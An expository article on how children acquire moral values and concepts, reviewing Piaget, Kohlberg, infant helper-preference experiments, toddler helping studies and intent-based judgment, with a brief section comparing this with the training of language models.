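# How children acquire moral and social values on top of developing concepts

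## Drives, concepts and values, and the order in which they arrive

Moral development is the process by which people form and keep revising their views about how they ought to treat one another. Psychologists who study it look mostly at concerns with other people's welfare, rights and fair treatment, and at the judgments, feelings and actions that go with those concerns. Infants hit, bite and kick the people who look after them, but, as Dahl and Srinivasan point out in *Moral Development* (2026), they typically grow into children who condemn most forms of violence.

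Explanations of the change fall into three families. Nativists hold that evolution equipped humans with a moral sense. Socialization theorists study how parents and other adults bring children to adopt the values of their culture. Constructivists think children work morality out for themselves as they try to make sense of their dealings with other people. Nativists now leave room for cultural learning, and socialization theorists no longer try to refute nativism, so the argument is mostly about how much each process contributes. Much of that argument is about timing, or how much a child already wants and understands when other people begin to teach her right from wrong.

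### One truck, at two and at six

A two-year-old girl at a playgroup wants a red truck that another child has brought from home. She takes it, and howls when her father makes her let go. At six, she finds a truck under her bed that a friend left behind after a visit, and the next morning she takes it to school and gives it back without being asked. Describing what changed requires four terms that people tend not to distinguish in everyday talk.

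A *drive* is a motive whose basic trigger is set by the genome, such as hunger, fear or distress at another's cry. Children don't have to be taught to rage at losing something. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described infants of 8 to 12 months flying into a violent rage when someone took a toy from them and gave it to another child. He also described infants of 12 months handing over their own toys. Giving therefore appears about as early as possessiveness, and it isn't by itself evidence that the child is following a moral rule. Piaget thought these reactions were necessary for a later idea of fairness but far from sufficient, because on their own they only make the child swing unpredictably between selfishness and sympathy.

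A *concept* is a learned mental representation that sorts things or events and supports inference. A child who recognizes something as a bird can guess that it may fly off. Concepts also recombine, so a thinker can use the same one in many different thoughts, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The concept that matters for the truck is ownership. An owner normally has the right to use a thing, decide whether others may use it, and give it away or sell it, according to the encyclopedia's entry on ownership. By the age of two, children can already point out who owns an object (Blake and Harris, 2009), so the girl may well have known whose truck she was taking. For Blake and Harris, a mature understanding of ownership requires more, including knowing how giving differs from stealing.

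A learner's *world model* is all of its concepts together with its expectations about how things work. At two, the girl's world model covered trucks, fathers and what happens when you pull hard, but probably included little about property.

A *norm* is a rule about what should be done that members of a group expect one another to follow. Rules against theft and promise-breaking are norms. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) gives another example, the rule about how close to stand to someone while talking. The playgroup had a norm against snatching before the girl knew about it, and she encountered it as an obstacle when her father stopped her.

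A *value* is a lasting standard or aim, stated in terms of concepts, that guides a person's or system's choices. The six-year-old, for example, might hold the value "Things go back to the people they belong to." She needs some concept of belonging to hold it, whereas a newborn can be hungry without any concept of food.

The girl may return the truck without having the value, because she expects a scolding if her mother finds it or praise for taking it back. Researchers on norms call that kind of motivation instrumental, and it would no longer lead her to return the truck if she expected neither scolding nor praise. Intrinsic motivation would remain without them, though it doesn't always determine what a person does. A diner can feel motivated to follow the rule about leaving a 20% tip and still leave nothing. *Internalization* is the process by which a rule first enforced by others comes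 to guide behavior when nobody enforces it. For the girl to have acquired the value, this would have to happen between the scene with the father at the playgroup and the one with the truck in the schoolbag.

### What appears when

Within hours of birth, newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry. They also follow shapes laid out like a face, which suggests that some capacity to represent the world is unlearned. Researchers still argue over whether anything so early counts as a concept. During the first year, infants begin to track objects and agents and show expectations about them. In some experiments they also prefer a helpful puppet to an obstructive one, though other laboratories have had trouble repeating this result.

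Around the first birthday children start to help, for instance by handing back something an adult has dropped. Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality*, doubt that this early helping is moral. They think one-year-olds mainly want to join in. An infant who helps once often prefers to play the next time, even when helping would take almost no effort. In the same months infants hit more, and they sometimes hit or kick people without any sign of anger or apparent reason. Families respond strongly to both helping and hitting, with encouragement or disapproval. Children learn some of this early, and at 16 months they can anticipate that their mothers will forbid certain actions, according to work cited in *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*. By the second birthday most children sometimes try to comfort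 a person in distress.

Children change most in their third and fourth years. On Dahl and Srinivasan's timeline, by their third birthday children often protest when one puppet destroys another's property. They also show guilt over their own misbehavior, judge that hitting is wrong, and explain that it hurts. At three or four, they typically say that hitting would be wrong even if an adult allowed it. Between three and four, they also develop a concept of belief that they can put into words, which they need to say that someone acted on a mistaken belief.

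Children take somewhat longer to understand norms. Tomasello (2025) argues in *Children's developing understanding of social norms* that norms influence children from birth, but that children grasp them as norms only between three and five. In those years they begin to enforce norms on other people, using words like "should" and "must". By five, they can invent the rules of a game and treat them as binding on all players.

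Later changes are mostly refinements. When dividing things between a rich character and a poor one, three- and four-year-olds give both the same amount, while five- and six-year-olds give more to the poor one. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* notes that by age nine, children's norms of fairness differ across cultures. Children of 10 or 11 know more about racial inequality than those of five or six, and are more likely to correct for it when they hand out resources.

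These ages are averages, and the order is better established than the ages themselves. Children in many societies seem to start taking part in norms at about the same age, but Dahl and Srinivasan call for research in a wider range of communities before anyone decides how much of moral development is universal.

### Where Piaget and Kohlberg started

Researchers developed much of the modern timeline by challenging Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who built on Piaget's work. Both held that young children understand morality as rules that other people impose and back with punishment.

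Piaget and his collaborators asked children about lies, theft, punishment and the game of marbles. He concluded that for the youngest of them, "Right is to obey the will of the adult." He gave two reasons. First, adults issue rules whose reasons a small child cannot follow, about baths and bedtimes as much as about lying, and the child accepts them out of a one-sided respect. Second, small children do not separate moral laws from physical ones. Until seven or eight, Piaget argued, a child thinks that the sun stays away at night because it is not *allowed* out. The child sees a rule against lying as the same kind of law, so breaking it is bad whatever the speaker intended. In the best-known illustration, recounted by Crain (1985) in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, one boy breaks 15 cups while trying to help his mother and another breaks one while trying to steal cookies. Younger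 children think the first boy did worse.

Piaget divided the development of children's sense of justice into three rough periods. Until seven or eight, children consider whatever adults command to be just, and they see punishment as part of what makes an act wrong, so lying would be allowed if nobody punished it. More than three-quarters of the children under eight believed that objects and nature punish wrongdoing. From about eight to eleven, children put equality above authority. From eleven or twelve, they temper equality by allowing for each person's circumstances. Piaget attributed this development to cooperation with other children. Adults can demand obedience, but he argued that only quarrelling and making up with equals gives a child a reason to want rules that bind both sides.

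Kohlberg's *Stages of Moral Development* (1971) puts the starting point even lower, at a stage 0 in which a child calls good whatever she likes and bad whatever hurts her, and has no concept of a rule. At stage 1, the child judges an act by its physical consequences and defers to power without question. Kohlberg told children stories, such as one about Heinz, who steals a drug to save his dying wife because he cannot afford to buy it, and scored the reasons they gave for their judgments. A stage 1 child typically says that stealing is bad "because you'll get punished".

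There are reasons to be cautious about both men's conclusions. Kohlberg's core sample was 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16. He added younger children later, but explaining why a man should or should not rob a druggist is a hard test for a five-year-old, who may understand more than she can defend in an interview. Piaget credited small children with more than summaries of his theory usually suggest. He wrote that affection for their parents leads them to acts of generosity and even self-sacrifice that nobody has prescribed, and that children under eight already think it unjust when an adult punishes a fault that never happened. Hammond (2014), in *Children's early helping in action*, points to a level of moral action in Piaget's theory that comes before any reasoning about rules.

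Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel broke with the theory in the 1970s, after finding that quite young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. Researchers now commonly accept, as *Why be moral?* puts it, that young children act well because they care about others and want to do what they consider right, and not chiefly from obedience or fear. Piaget would have expected the six-year-old with the truck to be thinking about what adults command, while his successors would expect her to mention her friend.

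### Two orders for a learner

Suppose someone were designing a learner from scratch and had to decide when to put its goals in.

If goals were installed first, they could refer only to what the learner could detect at the start. It could have goals such as "seek sweetness" or "make that noise stop", but not "keep promises", because it would not yet have a concept of a promise. Its world model would develop later, but the original goals would keep responding to their original triggers, which might be poor stand-ins for what the designer intended.

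Alternatively, the world model could come first. The designer could then aim a goal directly at promises, since the learner would already know what they are. But the learner would have understood promises for some time without caring about them, and would presumably have picked up habits along the way. A goal added late would have to compete with those habits.

Children have drives from birth, so they do not build a model of the world before anything motivates them. But a drive such as distress at hearing a cry is very different from a rule about property, and the values that adults care about most require concepts that no newborn has. Parents begin teaching values before children have all of these concepts. They react to hitting and helping from about the child's first birthday, some two years before children can talk about what another person believes.

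After that, concepts and values influence each other's development. Children who better understand words for what people may and must do at 18 months tend to enforce norms more at two and a half, according to research reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on norms. Dahl and Killen describe a similar link at ages four to six. Children who understand that other people can hold false beliefs are more likely to reward merit, even when a boy has been making dolls or a girl has been making trucks. General differences in maturity or language could explain some of these correlations. Influence may also run the other way. Piaget thought that children learn to attend to intentions because cooperation repeatedly forces them to compare their own point of view with someone else's.

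In a well-known 2007 model, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people have an innate mechanism for acquiring norms, and that the content of those norms comes from culture. The mechanism detects cues that a norm exists, identifies what the norm requires, and passes this information to a second innate mechanism, which stores the norm and motivates people to comply and to punish violators. If Sripada and Stich are right, a child does not need a separate reason to care about each new norm, because storing it brings the motivation to follow it. The psychologist Celia Heyes argues instead that children begin with general-purpose learning and acquire any specialized mechanisms for norms from their culture, much as they learn to read.

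### Why people who study AI ask about childhood

A language model is a program that learns to produce text, and developers usually train one in two broad steps. The first and largest is *pretraining*, in which the model picks up most of its skills and knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text from the pieces before it, across an enormous collection of writing. *Post-training* then turns the pretrained model into an assistant with set behavior, partly through examples of good answers and partly through *reward*, a signal that makes the behavior or thought preceding it more likely to recur. One common method bases the reward on people's judgments of the model's answers. Most deliberate teaching of values has happened in post-training, so language models come much closer than children do to forming a world model before acquiring goals.

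In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a mistake to add values to a model only at the end of training. They argue that such values are superficial, which would explain why users can so often talk a model out of them. In their account, this order became usual because early models were too weak for anyone to worry about their values. They propose rewriting the pretraining text so that it carries chosen values from the start. The text would present the model as a single "I" who reads books, talks with teachers and relatives, and meets simple ideas before hard ones. They compare this with bringing up a child. They acknowledge that the comparison is risky, but point out that humans are the only known examples of a general intelligence that has taken on human values. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

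Unlike a child, a model begins pretraining with nothing like hunger or distress at another's cry, and it reads about quarrels over toys but never takes part in one. Aydin and colleagues also say that a model absorbs whatever values its pretraining text contains. The comparison with childhood does not clearly support their plan. Parents start teaching long before a child's concepts are complete, much as the plan proposes, but a rule about returning a friend's truck is no use to a child who has no idea of ownership. Aydin and colleagues accept a similar limit for models, which need basic language before they can take part in a conversation.

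## What infants prefer before anyone teaches them

Around a child's first birthday, parents start correcting how she treats other people. A preference for kind behavior that appears well before then could plausibly be inborn, and psychologists have tested several thousand infants for one. The early results were very strong, but later ones are much weaker, and the largest experiment found no preference.

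### The hill experiment

The best-known evidence comes from a puppet show described in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007). Infants of six and ten months watched a wooden circle with large plastic eyes, the climber, try twice to get up a hill and slide back each time. On its third try, either a triangle pushed it to the top from behind, or a square pushed it to the bottom from above. The infants watched these two endings in turn until they grew used to them and looked less. An experimenter then offered them the triangle and the square to see which one they would reach for.

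Medical Xpress (2007) reported that all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If infants picked at random, all 12 six-month-olds would choose the helper in about one of every 4,000 experiments.

Infants might just like things that push upward, so the researchers ran a control condition in which the circle had no eyes and never moved by itself. The other shapes were then pushing an object, not helping or hindering anyone, and the infants showed no preference. A third experiment added a neutral character that neither helped nor hindered. Infants chose the helper over the neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer, so they seemed both to like the helper and to avoid the hinderer.

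The infants were bystanders who had never dealt with either shape and had nothing to gain from the outcome. For this reason, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom claim that the infants' evaluations have "one crucial component of genuine moral judgements", as quoted by the science journalist Jason Goldman.

Scarf, Imuta, Colombo and Hayne (2012) had a simpler explanation. In the original show, the climber bounced as if pleased when it reached the top of the hill, but not when it ended up at the bottom. Infants might have reached for whichever shape they associated with the bouncing. Scarf and colleagues tested this by changing where the climber bounced. When it bounced at the top, infants chose the helper, but when it bounced at the bottom, they chose the hinderer.

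Hamlin replied in 2015 that the new version had lost the cues that show an infant what the climber is trying to do. In her version, the climber's pupils were fixed so that it looked uphill, and its speed varied so that climbing looked deliberate and sliding back did not. At the end, it moved only because another character was pushing it. Infants again preferred the helper. This is a reasonable answer, since nobody can recognize help without knowing what the recipient wants. But it also means that the effect depends on details as small as where the climber's eyes point, which a laboratory could easily get wrong.

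### How strong is the preference?

Margoni and Surian (2018), in *Infants’ Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, combined 61 results from 26 published and unpublished studies of 1,244 children aged 4 to 32 months. In all of these studies the children showed a preference with their hands, for instance by reaching for a puppet or giving it a treat. On average, 68 percent chose the character that had behaved well. Studies that find no preference often stay unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 64 percent.

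The average combines results that varied by scenario and laboratory, but not by age. Children favored characters who gave things over characters who took them 77 percent of the time, but helpers over hinderers only 63 percent of the time. Hamlin and her collaborators, who produced about half of the results, found a preference in 71 percent of children, compared with 64 percent in other laboratories.

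Margoni and Surian also noticed an odd pattern in the small studies. Twenty-four of the 61 results came from groups of 16 infants, and in eight of those groups exactly 12 infants chose the good character. If the true rate of choosing that character were 64 percent, one would expect this result in three or four of the 24 groups. Twelve is the smallest number out of 16 that is statistically significant on a one-sided test, which looks only for a preference in the predicted direction.

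It is worth working out what a group of 16 can show. The stricter and more usual test is two-sided, and asks how often coin flips would give a split at least this uneven in either direction. A split of 12 to 4 or worse comes up 7.7 percent of the time, which misses the customary 5 percent threshold. A split of 13 to 3 or worse comes up 2.1 percent of the time, so 13 infants out of 16 have to choose the helper. Now suppose the true rate is 64 percent. The chance of getting 13 or more is

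- 13 of 16: 560 × 0.64¹³ × 0.36³ = 7.9 percent
- 14 of 16: 120 × 0.64¹⁴ × 0.36² = 3.0 percent
- 15 of 16: 16 × 0.64¹⁵ × 0.36 = 0.7 percent
- 16 of 16: 0.64¹⁶ = 0.1 percent

or about 12 percent in all. Seven out of eight such studies would miss a preference that really existed. A failed replication with 16 infants is therefore weak evidence against the hill experiment. But the same arithmetic is awkward for the original. If 64 percent was the true rate in 2007, the chance of getting 12 out of 12 and then at least 14 out of 16 was less than one in 5,000. Either the original show worked far better than the average one, or the 2007 infants were an extraordinarily lucky sample.

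### Thirty-seven laboratories

The field needed a much larger sample, and ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, set out to get one. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025), including Hamlin, tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months at 37 laboratories on five continents and could use the data from 567 of them. They registered their plan in advance and showed the hill events on a screen so that every laboratory presented the same thing.

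In the social condition, with a climber trying to get up the hill, 49.34 percent of infants chose the helper. In the nonsocial condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85 percent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 percent or from the other.

These percentages correspond to 187 of 379 infants and 105 of 188. A sample of 379 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so this version of the hill show did not produce a preference close to 64 percent. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the effect is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

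The researchers had to leave out a large number of infants, 451, which may have hidden a preference, though it is hard to see why infants with a preference would have dropped out more often than the rest. Lucca and colleagues first reported that infants who had habituated, meaning they looked less as they got used to the events, were more likely to choose the helper or the character that pushed up. A few months later, they published a correction explaining that this pattern held only in the nonsocial condition and that there was no such effect across both conditions together.

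A better objection is that ManyBabies showed infants a film instead of a live puppet show. *Prosocial evaluation* (Tan, 2024), a graduate student's informal meta-analysis updating Margoni and Surian's work, found larger effects with live shows than with films, and nobody has yet run a live hill show on the scale of ManyBabies. Still, Tan's overall estimate for choices made by hand was only 58 percent, and he calculated that a study would need 224 infants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a preference that small. No study in his meta-analysis came close to that number, while ManyBabies exceeded it and found no preference.

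A newer meta-analysis, *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, was written in response to the ManyBabies result and seems to contradict it. It combines 181 results from 4,036 infants and again arrives at 64 percent. This is partly because, when experiments differ a good deal, the usual averaging method gives a very large study only slightly more weight than a small one. With the amount of variation that Margoni and Surian estimated, a result from 379 infants would count about twice as much as one from 16. The new analysis also finds smaller effects in larger samples. It detects no publication bias, but this pattern is what one would expect if small studies with disappointing results were missing from the analysis.

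Some studies still get positive results. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a successful replication with a different show, in which the characters respond to someone who has lost a ball. The paper suggests that the ball show may produce a larger effect than the hill show. The study also measured where infants looked rather than what they reached for, which may be less noisy because an infant reaches only once and may grab the wrong thing. The same infants had trouble with characters who behaved inconsistently.

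Together, the experiments make it plausible that infants have a modest preference for helpers in some situations, particularly live scenes of giving and taking. They no longer support the claim that nearly every six-month-old prefers a helper.

### Five-day-old babies

By six months, an infant has been fed, picked up and put down by other people many times. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested babies about five days old, to reduce that experience to almost nothing. At a hospital in Catania, Italy, each baby sat on a parent's lap 30 centimeters from a screen, where two short animations of gray, faceless balls played side by side in a loop. Each baby had two one-minute trials, and the animations swapped sides in between. Someone who did not know which animation was on which side then measured how long each baby had looked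 at each one.

In the first experiment, 18 of the 36 babies watched two animations of a pair of balls that moved by themselves. In one animation, a ball approached the other ball. In the second, it came near and then backed away. These babies looked at the approach for 44.5 seconds on average and at the avoidance for 25.1 seconds. The other 18 babies, a control group, saw the same ball make the same movements around a second ball that never moved. They looked at each animation for about 31 seconds.

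In the second experiment, again with 36 babies, the balls acted out a simplified version of the hill show. Babies looked at the helping scene for 45.6 seconds and the hindering scene for 30.1 seconds. Control babies, who saw an inert ball on the slope, showed no reliable difference overall, although they looked longer at the downward push in the first minute. A liking for upward movement is therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

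The third experiment repeated the helping and hindering scenes with 18 new babies and got nearly the same result, 45.2 seconds against 28.2. It had no control group because Geraci was moving to another university and lost access to newborns before the team could test one.

A sample of 90 babies is small for such a large claim, and all of them were White and had Italian parents. The researchers excluded another 27, mostly because they looked almost entirely at one side of the screen. In each experiment, 14 of the 18 babies in the social condition looked longer at the friendlier scene. That is the smallest number out of 18 that reaches statistical significance in a two-sided test, though the differences in looking time were stronger evidence. After ManyBabies, it would be unwise to rely on the result until an independent laboratory has repeated the study with a full set of controls.

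If the finding is right, it is hard to see how the babies could have learned this preference. They could not have seen anything like these scenes in the womb, and since birth people had approached them to prick their heels for blood tests as well as to cuddle and feed them. Hamlin, who co-led the study, said in UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts* that the result "could be telling us something really important about human nature".

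Geraci and colleagues note that babies might prefer to look at things that move in harmony, without any sense that one is helping the other. A ball that helps a climber moves in the direction the climber has been trying to go, while a ball that hinders moves against it. The control condition cannot rule out this explanation, because the other ball has nothing to move in harmony with once the climber is inert. The researchers also accept that the preference may be social and not moral.

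### Looking and choosing

Longer looking in the newborn study may not show a preference, because infants also look longer at what is new or surprising. In a large meta-analysis, *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) found that infants look longer both at things that appear different and at events that conflict with what they expect. Many experiments rely on this. If infants stare at a ball that seems to pass through a wall, researchers conclude that they did not expect it to.

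Researchers may read a long look as a sign of liking in one experiment and of surprise in another. In the 2007 hill study, for example, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom let infants choose between the helper and the hinderer, and also showed them the climber approaching each one. The ten-month-olds reached for the helper but looked longer when the climber approached the hinderer, presumably because they found that strange. The six-month-olds also reached for the helper but looked equally long at both approaches.

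A reach is easier to interpret than a look because the infant gives up one object to get another. For roughly this reason, Margoni and Surian left out studies that measured only looking. But newborns can't reach, so the newborn study had to rely on looking. It shows that the babies told the two scenes apart and that one held their attention. It doesn't show that they liked the helper, wanted it nearby or would have acted differently toward it.

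Brain recordings have a similar limitation. Soleimani, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Neural Correlates of Infants’ Sociomoral Evaluations*, recorded electrical activity from infants' scalps while they watched one character struggle to open a box and another help or hinder it. Hinderers produced a larger response than helpers in a signal that researchers associate with social processing, but not in one they associate with attention. The recordings gave no evidence that infants were more inclined to approach or withdraw from either character, so infants can apparently distinguish helping from hindering without a measurable preference.

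### Toddlers who help without being asked

Children who prefer helpful characters may not help others themselves. Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested helping directly in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*. They put 24 children aged 18 months in a room with an unfamiliar adult who kept running into small difficulties. For example, he dropped a clothespin and could not reach it, or bumped into the doors of a closed cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Each task had a control version in which the adult did not need help, such as throwing the clothespin on the floor deliberately.

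For the first ten seconds the adult looked only at the object. For the next ten he also looked at the child, and then he said aloud what the problem was. He never asked for help, and the children got no reward or praise for giving it. Even so, 22 of the 24 helped at least once, mostly within the first ten seconds, before he had looked at them. In six of the ten tasks, children did the helpful thing more often when the adult needed help than in the control version. To help, they had to work out what he was trying to do, a skill that develops over the first two years. Three young chimpanzees raised by humans also fetched objects that the adult couldn't reach, but they didn't reliably help with the other kinds of problem.

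Toddlers seem to help without expecting anything in return, and rewarding them can make them help less later. Warneken and Tomasello tested the effect of rewards in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008). In the first phase, children helped an adult pick up things he had dropped. One group received a small toy each time, a second received praise, and a third received nothing. In the second phase, nobody received anything. Children who had been getting toys helped a little over half of the time, while those in the other two groups still helped more than 80 percent of the time.

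Warneken and Tomasello took this as a sign that toddlers help because they want to, and that rewards weaken that desire. Psychologists had long known of the same effect in older children, who draw less for pleasure after someone has rewarded them for drawing. But the toddlers in the first group may simply have learned to expect a toy, and been disappointed or decided that the game was over when the toys stopped. The experiment had only about a dozen children in each group, so it cannot settle which explanation is right. Still, the children who had received nothing kept helping, which is difficult to explain if they were helping for a reward. The result also suggests that material rewards are a poor way to sustain helping, much as severe threats seem to be a poor way to sustain obedience.

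None of this shows that the wish to help is inborn. By 18 months, adults have been asking a child to hand them things, and praising her when she does, for half a year or more. Developmental psychologists including Audun Dahl, Jeremy Carpendale and Stuart Hammond argue that helping grows out of these exchanges. Parents *scaffold* it by setting up a task so that the child can manage part of it, prompting her and then thanking her. Adults treat a toddler's wish to join in as help, and over time it develops into a wish to help.

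Dahl and colleagues tested part of this experimentally in *Explicit Scaffolding Increases Simple Helping in Younger Infants* (2017). They gave 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months a series of simple chances to help, and encouraged and praised half of the infants. Among infants younger than 15 months, those who were encouraged helped twice as often as the others, and they kept helping more for several trials after the encouragement stopped. Encouragement made no difference to the older infants.

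*Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2013) tested whether parents are responsible for early helping. Two-year-olds had the chance to help a stranger, and the experimenters varied whether a parent was in the room and what the parent did. The children helped equally often in every case. This shows that two-year-olds don't need prompting to help, but not much about how they came to help, because a child who learned to help at 13 months would behave the same way. The two sets of results fit together quite well if encouragement matters most when children are just beginning to help and has had most of its effect by 18 months.

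Another experiment tests more directly whether toddlers care about the other person or just like taking part. In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* (2012), Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, as the children watched an adult who needed help. The pupils stayed wider when nobody helped, and narrowed about as much when somebody else helped as when the child did. A child who only wanted to take part should have been frustrated to see someone else step in. So by age two, at least some of the motive for helping seems to concern the other person's problem. But these children could already have had a year of encouragement, so this study also leaves open where the motive comes from.

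### What could be inborn, at most

If all of the positive findings are correct, including the newborn study, babies would be born with a tendency to watch scenes in which one agent goes along with another. They would also be upset by another baby's cry, and Geraci and colleagues cite work in which infants as young as three months show concern for someone in distress. Within a year or so, they would be inclined to get involved in what other people are trying to do. These would be drives, or at least biases of attention that drives could build on. They could matter a great deal to later learning, because a baby who watches helping more closely has more chances to learn what helping is.

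But liking helpers isn't the same as having a view about how anyone ought to behave. A swindler, for example, also prefers honest business partners. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom pointed out that every social animal benefits from recognizing which individuals may help or harm it. Few people would credit a chick with moral views, yet newly hatched female chicks that have never seen another animal may avoid an aggressor more than its victim, according to research that Geraci and colleagues review.

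Infants may not see the helper as good in general. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* suggests instead that an infant who sees one character help another concludes that the first cares about the second. On this interpretation, the hinderer is not the climber's friend. An infant could understand this and still have no reason to expect the helper to be kind to anyone else, or to want the helper for herself.

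The preference also does not seem to grow with age. Margoni and Surian found it no stronger at 32 months than at 4 months, although children learn a great deal about other people in between. Tan thinks the preference is therefore either innate or complete by three months. Alternatively, a single grab at one of two puppets may be too crude a measure to detect a change. But if the preference were the beginning of moral judgment, it should get stronger during the years when children start comforting people and protesting on their behalf.

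The evidence suggests, at most, that newborns have a reason to pay attention to other people and some readiness to care what happens to them. Nobody has found anything resembling a rule in infants.

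## The concepts and rules that moral judgments are built from

Infants may be drawn to helpers, but a child needs several more concepts before she can say of another girl, "She broke it on purpose, and it was his." She has to identify an agent, because people don't blame the wind for breaking a cup. She has to see the broken cup as a harm, or at least as a loss to somebody. She also has to know something about the other girl's mind. If the girl wanted the cup gone but accidentally knocked it off the table with her elbow before acting on that goal, she didn't break it intentionally. If she smashed it deliberately, believing it was trash, she acted on purpose but didn't mean to destroy anything that mattered to anyone. Finally, the child needs the concept of ownership to understand "his" and to see why breaking his cup is worse than if the girl had broken her own.

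Children have a basic grasp of agents, goals and ownership by about the age of two. Three-year-olds act on ownership even when the property isn't theirs. NPR Illinois (2015) reported that in an experiment led by the psychologist Keith Jensen, they took back their own stolen things almost 80 percent of the time, and when one puppet stole from another, they returned the stolen things nearly 60 percent of the time. They were less interested in punishment. When they could only leave a toy with the thief or put it where nobody could have it, more than half left it with the thief.

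Children take longer to use intention and belief in their moral judgments. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) consider working out which effects of an action a person intended to be central to moral judgment. For example, someone who raises a hand to answer a question may hit a neighbor who has just stood up, and an observer who sees only the blow will misjudge it.

### From outcome to intention

When Piaget told children about two boys who broke cups, the younger ones thought worse of the boy who broke more, whatever his intentions. But the task was difficult because a child had to remember two stories and weigh the damage against the motive. With simpler tasks, even three-year-olds can take intentions into account, according to *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*. Most researchers still find that children give intentions more weight as they get older, but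 disagree about when and why.

Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, compared children's judgments of accidents and failed attempts. At the Museum of Science in Boston, they read two stories to each of 293 children aged four to eight. In one pair, a boy throws a ball toward the bin where it belongs and accidentally breaks his mother's mirror, while another boy tries to break the mirror but the ball lands in the bin. The researchers checked that the child knew what each boy had wanted and what had happened, then asked whether each was a bad, naughty boy and whether he should be punished.

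Each child's answer about the first story is the easiest to interpret, because that story affected how the child judged the second. Older children condemned accidents much less often than younger ones. But about 70 percent of children condemned the failed attempt, and this hardly varied with age. Most four-year-olds blamed a boy who had done no damage, so they care about intentions, but they don't reliably accept a good intention as an excuse.

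Cushman and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that young children react automatically both to bad outcomes and to bad acts, such as pushing someone. A failed attempt to harm someone sets off the reaction to bad acts. An accident sets off only the reaction to bad outcomes, and nothing counteracts that reaction until the child has a concept of wrongness in which the absence of a bad intention matters.

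The questions about naughtiness and punishment also produced different answers. Among children asked first about an accident, 53 percent of those asked about punishment thought the culprit should be punished, but only 34 percent of those asked about naughtiness called him naughty. For failed attempts the pattern reversed, with 77 percent calling him naughty and 56 percent wanting punishment. Four-year-olds didn't show this difference, but it had appeared by five and was largest at eight. Adults also judge wrongness and punishment differently. They think two nannies who each leave a baby in a hot car have done something equally wrong, but if only one baby dies, they would punish that nanny much more severely.

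Cushman and colleagues conclude that children acquire a new concept of wrongness, which then restrains an older tendency to punish whoever causes damage. Their best evidence is that the order of the questions affected children's answers about punishment. When the punishment question came first, 52 percent wanted to punish the accident, compared with only 30 percent when they had just decided whether the culprit was naughty. Answering the punishment question first had almost no effect on judgments of naughtiness. This one-way influence is hard to explain if children were only getting better at understanding minds or controlling their impulses. However, the study compared different children at each age, so it can't show that any particular child's judgments of naughtiness changed before her judgments about punishment. The researchers also had to discard 28 percent of the four-year-olds' responses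 because the children had misunderstood the stories.

Some of the disagreement about ages comes from the wording of questions. In two widely cited earlier studies, even adults seemed to ignore intentions. In one story, Kevin means to scare his friend Rob with a tarantula but gives him a puppy by mistake. The researchers asked, "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?" Giving someone a puppy is okay, so a person could reasonably say yes and still think badly of Kevin.

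Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016), in *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording*, told the same stories to 138 children and 31 adults. Across all ages, 96.3 percent of judgments followed the outcome when the researchers asked the original question, but only 25.7 percent did when they asked whether Kevin was good, bad or just okay. With the new question, the share of outcome-based judgments fell with age, from about 46 percent at four to five to 29 percent at five to six, 16 percent at seven to eight and 12 percent among adults. Judgments do shift toward intention with age, but most of the shift seems to happen before children are seven.

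Cushman and colleagues asked about the child rather than the act, so this criticism doesn't affect their results on naughtiness. Their results on punishment are less secure. Nobes and colleagues asked children who had punished according to the outcome whether the parents should still tell the culprit off if they knew what he had been trying to do. The four- and five-year-olds changed their answer 72 percent of the time. They may originally have been predicting what a parent who saw only the result would do, although the follow-up question was also rather leading.

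### Honest mistakes

A person can also cause harm because she is wrong about the facts. To judge her fairly, a child must understand that other people can have false beliefs. In a standard test, a girl puts her toy car in a blue box and leaves, and her father moves it to an orange one. The researcher asks the child where the girl will look for it. Children generally pass tests like this at around four, according to *False belief understanding in deaf children*. Some experiments that measure where infants look suggest a much earlier understanding, but psychologists dispute what they show.

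Killen, Mulvey and colleagues (2011), in *The accidental transgressor*, used a moral story in which a character has a false belief. A boy helping his teacher clean up throws away a paper bag without knowing that another child's cupcake is inside. The researchers tested 162 children aged about three and a half, five and a half, and seven and a half. Those who failed a standard false-belief test were more likely to think the boy had meant to do something wrong. In a second experiment with 46 children, those who failed also found it more acceptable to punish him.

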